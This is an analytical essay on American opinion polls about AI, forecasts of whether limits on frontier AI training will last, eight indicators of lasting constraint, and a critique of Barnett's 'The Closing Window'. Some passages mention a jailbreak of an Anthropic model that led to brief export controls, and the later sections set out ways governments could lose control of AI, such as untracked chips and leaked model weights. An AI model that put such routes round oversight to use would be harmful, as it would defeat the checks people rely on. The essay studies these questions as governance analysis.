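Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the longest series. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who are more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Pew's latest survey, of 3,488 adults, ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed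 the break-in at Hugging Face.

Other pollsters found that worry about AI dipped and then rose again. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then returned to 39 percent. Napolitan News Service (2025), which surveyed 1,000 registered voters, and Quinnipiac University (2026), which asks workers whether they fear for their own jobs, found a similar pattern. Worry also rose in two series that compare only 2023 with a later date, one from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and one from Reuters/Ipsos, which Konduparty (2026) reports.

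| Pollster | Answer | 2023 | Spring or summer 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 52% | 50% | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% (2026) |
| Napolitan | Programs like ChatGPT are bad for America | 34% | 28% | 40% (December 2025) |
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that AI may make own job obsolete | 24% | 21% | 30% (March 2026) |
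| Fox News | Extremely or very worried about AI | 56% | – | 63% (December 2025) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Concerned about increasing AI use | 68% | – | 73% (June 2026) |

Small changes in these figures mean little. If two polls have margins of error m₁ and m₂, the margin on the difference between them is

√(m₁² + m₂²)

Pew's margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points. If it was about the same in 2025, the margin on the change is about 2.5 points, so the rise from 50 to 52 percent could be due to chance. Gallup's 8-point rise would be hard to explain by chance in a survey of ordinary size.

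Worry about AI returned after mid-2025, even as use kept growing. Gallup's figures at that time had suggested that people were getting used to AI, as Grady and Castro's theory of tech panics predicts. The change was largest among adults under 30, where the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Fox News found that voters under 30 were three times as likely as voters over 65 to use AI every month, so familiarity doesn't seem to be calming them.

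Fear for jobs has grown more than fear of catastrophe. Pew found that 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried about technology making their jobs obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 53 percent of 4,531 adults had this fear in June.

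In 2023, 61 percent of Americans said AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In October 2026, 62 percent of registered voters said it could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The break-ins of summer 2026 therefore seem to have changed few voters' minds. The fear for jobs is growing faster, but it is less likely to sustain a limit on training, which addresses the fear of catastrophe more directly.

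### What people want done

In a poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 73 percent of 1,277 adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*. In a separate poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October, 84 percent saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign competition (74 percent), large corporations (73 percent) or illegal immigration (60 percent). The two findings often appear together, and NDTV wrongly presents them as results of a single Reuters/Ipsos poll.

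In August 2025, 71 percent of adults told the same pollster they were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The 84 percent is not evidence of a sudden jump from that level, because a "threat" to workers is a broader idea than permanent unemployment and the figure covers registered voters rather than all adults. The September poll also found that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, the highest share since March and up from 36 percent in August. With about 1,300 people in each poll, the margin of error on that 3-point change would be nearly 4 points.

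Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. In the September poll, 55 percent called a slowdown a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. In an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). This view was just as common before the summer's incidents. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 65 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly.

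In a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most wanted AI development slowed and very few wanted it stopped. Public opinion is therefore closer to something like Amodei's waiting period than to the complete halt that the group Irreplaceable is campaigning for.

Voters in both parties lean towards regulation, Democrats more strongly than Republicans. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter rules. The AP-NORC poll found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of voters doubted the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that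 has hardly changed since 2023. Companies can use that distrust to argue against any particular bill, even though most voters want regulation.

### How much attention AI gets

Downs's cycle concerns attention rather than opinion. Someone can favour strict rules for AI and hardly ever think about them. Pollsters use "salience" to mean the attention an issue gets, and they often measure it with an open-ended question. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name several problems, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories.

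In Gallup's 1–19 July survey (Gallup 2026), fewer than 0.5 percent of answers fell into "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI. The share never exceeds 1 percent in Gallup's seven-month trend table. By comparison, 25 to 30 percent named the government or poor leadership. The measure may understate concern about AI, because Gallup could count someone who fears losing a job to AI under unemployment. But AI would still be far down the list if the true share were three times as high.

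More people express concern about AI when the pollster names it as an issue. In a survey of 5,062 adults that ended on 4 October, half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, according to Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026). About as many (48 percent) were very concerned about people being unable to find work, but 74 percent were very concerned about gasoline and energy prices. The exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote also named the subject, which makes it easy for voters to agree that it matters.

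On Gallup's measure, public attention to AI has never come near the peak that terrorism reached in 2001. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) reports that 46 percent of Americans named terrorism as the top problem a month after the attacks of 11 September, and less than 1 percent did so in August 2026. Yet the Transportation Security Administration, which Congress created in November 2001, still screens airline passengers. Downs expected agencies to outlive the public's interest in this way. Low attention may therefore hinder passing a federal limit on AI more than keeping one, unless industry lobbying weakens the limit in the way Coffee describes.

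Majority support alone often isn't enough to pass a law. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with the law on 39 state policies. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time, and more often on issues that got more attention. In April 2013, when polls showed that around 90 percent of Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, a Senate proposal to extend the checks failed with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. An AI bill would face the same threshold, and even if it passed, polls couldn't be used to predict whether a later administration would enforce it.

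Data centers may be an exception. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that seven in ten Americans opposed building one near them, 48 percent strongly. Opponents can attend a council meeting or sign a petition, and a town can pass a moratorium without the 60 Senate votes that a federal law usually needs. Training runs don't have neighbours in the same sense, so limits on training have no comparable local group to defend them.

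### Opinion on nuclear power and modified food

Opinion about older technologies has changed far more than the rules on them. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who favoured nuclear energy fell from 62 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in 2016, then rose to 61 percent in 2025. The federal licensing requirement stayed in place throughout, though there was little pressure to change it because few developers were trying to build reactors.

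In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 66 percent of Europeans said they worried about genetically modified organisms in food. When the 2019 survey asked people to choose their main concerns about food from a list, 27 percent picked genetically modified ingredients. The questions differ too much to show whether worry fell, but by 2019 modified food was not among most Europeans' main concerns. The EU still did not loosen its rules until 2026, and then only for some gene-edited plants. Once a limit becomes law, it appears able to survive without continued public worry.

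### What AI researchers want

AI researchers were much more divided than the public about the pace of development. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make the researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35 percent chose somewhat or much slower progress, 27 percent chose the current speed, and 38 percent chose somewhat or much faster progress.

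Respondents who preferred faster progress may still have worried about the risks. About 70 percent of all respondents thought society should give more priority to AI safety research. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, put the chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of such an outcome within the next decade at more than 10 percent, The Straits Times reports. Many researchers gave estimates in that range in the 2023 survey, but the survey question set no time limit.

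Only about 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, so those with strong views may be overrepresented. The survey also predates the incidents and company pauses of 2026, which could have changed researchers' minds in either direction. Respondents answered on the assumption that everyone would slow down equally, so a researcher who preferred slower progress on those terms could still oppose a pause at only one company or in only one country.

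### Forecasts of limits on AI

Forecasters have paid far more attention to when AI will reach a given level of ability than to whether governments will limit it. Ritesh Malik expects no sweeping American law before 2029, but he told NDTV that he expects Congress to question the heads of AI companies and examine the data center build-out. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, thought safety research and regulation would slow frontier models "marginally". Neither gave a probability, so their predictions would be hard to score later.

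The usefulness of a forecast about regulation depends on its resolution terms, the conditions that decide whether it came true. "Congress will regulate frontier AI by 2029" would come true if Congress required incident reports, even if no developer delayed a model because of them. A forecast of a "pause" would need to specify whether a two-week pause at one company counts.

General timeline forecasts treat regulation differently. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, but told them to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. A long halt to training would arguably violate that assumption, so the answers provide little evidence about how likely a halt is. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when someone will announce a system that can pass a set of tests, including assembling a model car and holding a two-hour conversation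 with judges who try to identify it as a machine. Regulation that delayed such a system would also delay the date being forecast, so forecasters have to account for it, but they don't have to report how much it changed their estimates.

A forecast's median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not, cannot reveal that allowance. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, so that the median is five years away. A rule certain to delay it by one year would move the median to six years. A 20 percent chance of a rule that delays it by five years would also move the median to six, because

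0.8 × 6/10 + 0.2 × (6 − 5)/10 = 0.5

A forecaster who expects a short delay and one who thinks a long delay is possible but unlikely would publish the same date.

Other forecasts leave out regulation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors mostly work at Google DeepMind, places legal and regulatory constraints outside its scope. It estimates that effective computing power, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, grows about tenfold a year. This figure is the product of three annual factors, 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, which comes to 11.25 and is rounded down. If limits on data centers or a funding bust stopped investment from growing, the same arithmetic would give growth of 1.5 × 3, or 4.5 times a year. Over three years, effective computing power would grow about 90-fold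 instead of about 1,400-fold, so progress would slow a great deal but continue. Treating the tenfold figure as a prediction therefore assumes that no such limits or funding bust will stop investment from growing.

Forecasters who try to predict limits on AI have little evidence to calibrate on. No government has capped the training of frontier models, and the older cases of restraint give no base rate. A forecaster with a good record on elections or interest rates has had many similar events to learn from, but has probably never had to predict whether a government would keep a limit on a general-purpose technology.

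## Signs that would tell lasting constraint from a passing phase

Forecasters have few past cases to learn from, but they can decide in advance which events should change their minds about whether limits on AI will last. Those events must be visible before 2031, the earliest year a limit adopted in 2026 could pass the five-year test.

### What makes a sign useful

A sign is useful if it is much more likely to appear when limits last than when they fade, or the other way round. Intelligence analysts call such evidence diagnostic, as the CIA article *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* explains. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the CIA analyst Richards Heuer recommends listing the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then looking for the items that separate the hypotheses. In his example, a high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill but hardly helps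 to identify the illness.

Most news about AI policy would happen whether or not limits were going to last, so it is a poor sign of which to expect. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) mentions a fourth meeting planned for December. They had tariffs to discuss and would probably have met even if neither cared about AI. Members of Congress introduce bills they know will fail, and companies sign pledges they can drop. Better signs are usually actions that require someone to give up revenue, spend public money or fight a political ally.

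The strength of a sign is the ratio between its probability if limits last and its probability if they fade. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

O₁ = O₀ × P(sign | lasts) / P(sign | fades)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks limits have a 30 percent chance of lasting, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A sign then appears that had a probability of 0.6 if limits last and 0.2 if they fade. It was three times as likely if limits last, so the odds triple to about 1.29 and the chance rises to 1.29/2.29, or about 56 percent. If the sign has not appeared by the agreed date, the odds instead halve (0.4/0.8) and the chance falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent. A summit with a probability of 0.9 if limits last and 0.8 if they fade would raise the chance from 30 percent to only about 32.5 percent.

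*Bayes Theorem for Analysis* describes a procedure in which analysts judged only the likelihood ratio for each new item of evidence, and a computer kept track of the odds. People who disagree about the odds can then more easily agree on how much a sign should change them. A sign with a ratio of three would move a sceptic from 10 to 25 percent and an optimist from 60 to 82 percent.

Multiplying the ratios of several related signs overstates the case, so the probabilities for each new sign have to take the earlier ones into account. Suppose the first sign is a law creating an AI regulator and the second is a budget for that regulator. If the budget, considered alone, also has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, multiplying the two ratios gives 9 and a 79 percent chance that limits last. But once the law has passed, a budget is likely either way. If its probability is then 0.9 where limits last and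 0.75 where they fade, the second ratio is only 1.2, and the chance is 61 percent.

### Eight signs and their readings

The thresholds in the table are judgement calls, and stricter or looser ones would be defensible. Setting them now makes it harder to reinterpret an event later to suit one's expectations.

| Sign | Measure | Threshold | Look by | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
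| Legal power to block training | US federal law | An official can stop a training run of the size that developers are planning | January 2029 | Not met; bills only |
| Funded agency with inspectors | Federal budget and inspectors' legal access | $100 million a year in two successive budgets, with a right to enter developers' premises | October 2028 | Not met; federal testing is voluntary |
| Enforced penalty or blocked release | Orders and fines under an AI law | A 90-day delay, or a fine of 1 percent of annual revenue, that survives any appeal | December 2028 | Not met; a federal block in June lasted weeks |
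| Company pause that outlasts a rival's release | Dates of pauses and of competing releases | Work still on hold 90 days after a rival releases a better model | December 2027 | Too early; Anthropic's delay runs to at least January |
| Rule that survives a change of government | Enforcement before and after January 2029 | As strict as before, one year into the new presidency | January 2030 | Too early; chip export controls survived the 2025 change but became looser |
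| Slower progress while money is plentiful | Epoch's Capabilities Index and the largest companies' capital expenditure | Less than 7 points in 12 months while spending rises | December 2027 | Not met; about 16 points a year, with spending rising |
| Verified agreement between the United States and China | Published terms and completed checks | Each side has checked the other's compliance at least once | December 2028 | Not met; talks and an alert channel |
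| Restrictions kept after a market fall | Nasdaq and the AI rules in force | Rules still enforced a year after a fall of 30 percent | One year after such a fall | Not tested; the autumn fall was about 11 percent |

The bill closest to the first threshold is probably the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By the end of that month, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

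Losing its Republican co-author would hurt the bill. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, so if they all vote together, they will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. On 4 December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could end up in a final law.

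A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, points out that no existing statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or capability caps. Without a new law, a president who wanted to stop a training run would have to stretch general emergency laws, which courts may read narrowly and the next president may decline to use.

The budget threshold for an agency comes from an earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), that draft would have given $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models with their developers' consent. The largest developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and could have faced fines of up to $1 million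 per violation per day. But the audit requirements would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Renewing a law like that would be a much better sign of lasting constraint than passing it in the first place.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a July Bloomberg report that the White House might create a different kind of watchdog, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American brokers. Such a body could hire capable inspectors, but the companies it inspected might have a say in its budget and rules. It would meet the threshold only if Congress gave it secure funding and a legal right of entry.

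The federal government has already blocked a frontier model once, but only briefly, which shows why the third threshold includes a minimum length. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 went offline, and officials said it could return once Anthropic had fixed a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. On the seventh day Zvi, in *AI #173*, called such a fix impossible, because a model that can write secure code also knows how to attack insecure code. The administration lifted the controls by early July.

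This blocked release seems to be weak evidence of lasting constraint. It came from an administration that opposes most AI regulation, used a power meant for exports, and ended within weeks. Brief interventions of this kind seem about as likely if limits fade as if they last. A large fine under a law written for AI would be stronger evidence. California's frontier law allows at most $1 million per violation, while 1 percent of Anthropic's annual sales, at its October rate, is about $810 million.

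A pause is harder for a company to maintain once a competitor releases something better. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reserved the right to relax their safeguards or keep going if competitors do, so if company restraint were only temporary, it would be surprising for a pause to continue for 90 days after a superior release. Anthropic's first test comes in January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company has also postponed the full internal use of a frontier model, and that its shares had dropped below their offer price of $83 the week before the announcement. Shareholders may become less patient if the shares fall below that price again during a longer delay.

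The fifth sign, surviving a change of government, is almost the outcome itself, because it is part of the definition of a lasting constraint. Chip export controls have the best record so far, but it is mixed. Licensing records show that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. On 16 November the department tightened the controls with an interim rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through data centers abroad. Lau and colleagues report that Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips, which a later president could not simply cancel.

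U.S. and Chinese agreements on AI are still far from verification. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September statements, which provide for talks on risks and benefits and for a channel to report incidents. The White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two days before the November summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

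After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails. Neither promise would meet the threshold until each government could check whether the other was keeping it. Such checks would be good evidence of lasting constraint because both sides would have to reveal things they normally hide.

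The first three signs could all follow from one federal law, so together they are much weaker evidence than three independent signs would be. Company pauses and slower progress are also closely related, because the pauses might cause the slowdown. The least related signs are probably how a company behaves under competition, whether a rule survives an election, and whether it survives a crash.

### Finding the cause of a slowdown

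Slower progress could result from rules, a lack of money, a lack of chips or electricity, or technical difficulty, and each cause should leave different evidence.

| Cause | What changes first | Who slows down | What would restore the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A law takes effect, or developers come to expect one | Developers and models that the rule covers | Repeal or weaker enforcement |
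| Money | Borrowing gets more expensive or investors withdraw | Companies that depend on outside funding, in most countries | New funding, with the rules unchanged |
| Chips, power or construction | Deliveries slip and computing gets more expensive to rent | Companies without secure supplies, regulated or not | New capacity |
| Technical progress | Larger training runs bring smaller gains | Nearly everyone at the frontier | A new method |

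OpenAI's models from 2025 show how easy it is to credit the wrong cause when training runs stop growing. Each new GPT model had used roughly a hundred times more computing than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining. But it used less than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the larger run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Researchers had also found ways to improve a model with less computing. In January 2025, President Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rule for runs above 10²⁶ operations. If Congress had instead made that threshold a ceiling, GPT-5's smaller run would have seemed to prove that the ceiling worked.

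Delays caused by shortages can also look like the effect of opposition to data centers. In December 2025 Oracle postponed some of the data centers it was building for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. Ferra.ru's *Oracle отложила строительство дата-центров для OpenAI* (2025) attributes the delay to a lack of workers and the rising price of materials. Government policy played some part, since tariffs had contributed to the higher prices, but the tariffs were not aimed at AI.

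The order of events helps show whether a law caused a slowdown, but investors and developers also react to laws they expect. In November, for example, share prices fell before the new Congress had met. If construction slows while a bill is pending and the bill then fails, a slowdown caused by the bill should ease, while one caused by high interest rates should continue.

Comparing developers that a rule covers with developers that it does not is usually more informative. Let A be the yearly progress of the covered developers and B that of the others, with 0 for before the rule and 1 for after. The estimated effect is

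effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

If covered developers slowed from 15 index points a year to 9 while the others slowed from 14 to 12, the estimate would be −6 − (−2), or −4 points. The 2 points that both groups lost would reflect a shared cause, such as expensive chips.

This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and there are too few frontier developers to test that well. The groups also affect each other. If Chinese developers learn from American models, an American rule would slow them too, and the comparison would make the rule look weaker than it was. If researchers left the covered companies for the uncovered ones, the rule would look stronger than it was.

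Differences between companies in one country can also reveal a voluntary pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI temporarily slowed its work in August 2026 while Meta sped up. A general shortage of money or chips should have affected both companies, so the contrast supports OpenAI's explanation that it was working on safety. The evidence is weak, though, because it covers only two companies, and their circumstances differed: OpenAI had just had an incident, and Meta was trying to catch up.

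### "The Closing Window"

All these signs take time to appear, and waiting for them may do harm if limits become harder to impose in the meantime. Peter Barnett makes this argument in detail in *The Closing Window* (August 2026), which is about whether governments that wanted to restrain AI in the future would still be able to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

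Barnett starts from a plan in which governments would ban training above a set amount of computing, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that made the computing limit less effective, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models. Barnett then lists 15 ways, in four groups, that this plan could become harder or impossible.

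Governments might lose track of the hardware, because smugglers leave few records and some countries may refuse to cooperate or may hide chips at military sites. The computing limit might stop working if developers learn to train one model across many small sites, or need less computing to reach the same ability. Someone might create a model so dangerous that limiting training is no longer enough. Politics might also make the limits harder to maintain, for instance if the economy comes to depend on AI, the companies grow too influential, or the United States and China go to war.

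These problems can reinforce one another. Better training methods damage the plan more if many chips are missing from the records, because the owners of those chips can do more with them. Barnett considers five of the 15 developments almost impossible to reverse. Two concern better algorithms and new approaches to AI, and the other three concern dangerous models already built or released.

The difference between training a model and running it explains why he worries so much about the third group. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also creates many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. The June controls on Fable 5 worked quickly because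 Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled. Those controls could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

The speed of the second process is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of g a year, the time until it has fallen by a factor of K is

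t = ln K / ln g

Suppose a dangerous model needs a thousand times more computing than an unmonitored site can provide. Such a site could train the model after about 6.3 years at the slow rate, or about 1.7 years at the fast rate. A limit based on computing could therefore pass the five-year test at the slow rate but lose its purpose well before then at the fast rate. Restricting research would delay this, but Barnett accepts that the restrictions would be hard to enforce, and harder once AI systems do the research.

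Barnett assumes that sustained restraint of almost any kind needs international verification, because a country that slows alone risks falling behind. A modest slowdown in the United States would need less verification, and he acknowledges that much of his analysis would not apply to rules based on legal liability or company reports. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), he and Scher argued for an eventual worldwide halt to frontier AI and expected most alternatives to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. That position may explain why he sets such a high standard for effective restraint, but it does not make his account of chips or algorithms wrong.

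A bigger problem is that his definition of a dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help develop a catastrophically harmful successor, while the plan assumes that existing models do not meet this definition. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, largely with help from AI, makes that assumption doubtful. If current models already qualify, by his reasoning governments would have to monitor their use as well, and part of the window has already passed. A narrower definition would leave more time but would allow some models that he thinks governments should prevent.

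His own paper contains some of the evidence against his conclusion. A few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their distrust. Job losses could also increase support for restraint. American opinion in 2026 fits that possibility better than his fear of dependence, since worry about AI has grown along with its use.

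The record on tracking chips is mixed. In November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping supply restricted chips to China, on a list that limits its access to American technology. Lau and colleagues report that the department had investigated Megaspeed for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Nvidia has since begun requiring some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are. If regulators could soon account for nearly all large groups of chips, Barnett's first group of problems would look much less serious. More cases like Megaspeed, discovered years late, would support him.

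Barnett does not think anyone can identify the point of no return in advance. This uncertainty is a reason for governments to prepare early, and the steps he recommends, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report on their models' abilities, would cost much less than a halt. The uncertainty also makes his central claim hard to refute, because if that point has not arrived by 2030, it might still be close. The individual mechanisms he describes are easier to test. The case for urgency would weaken if the computing needed for a fixed level of ability stopped falling quickly, if training across scattered sites remained inefficient, or if engineers found a reliable way to prove that a developer had deleted a model.

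If he is right, the first sign in the table could mislead. In 2028, Congress might give an official the power to block training, but by then developers might already be able to train dangerous models on hardware that no regulator had found. The law would meet the sign's threshold without restraining those developers. Anyone using that sign would therefore also need to check what share of AI chips regulators can locate and how much computing a dangerous model needs.
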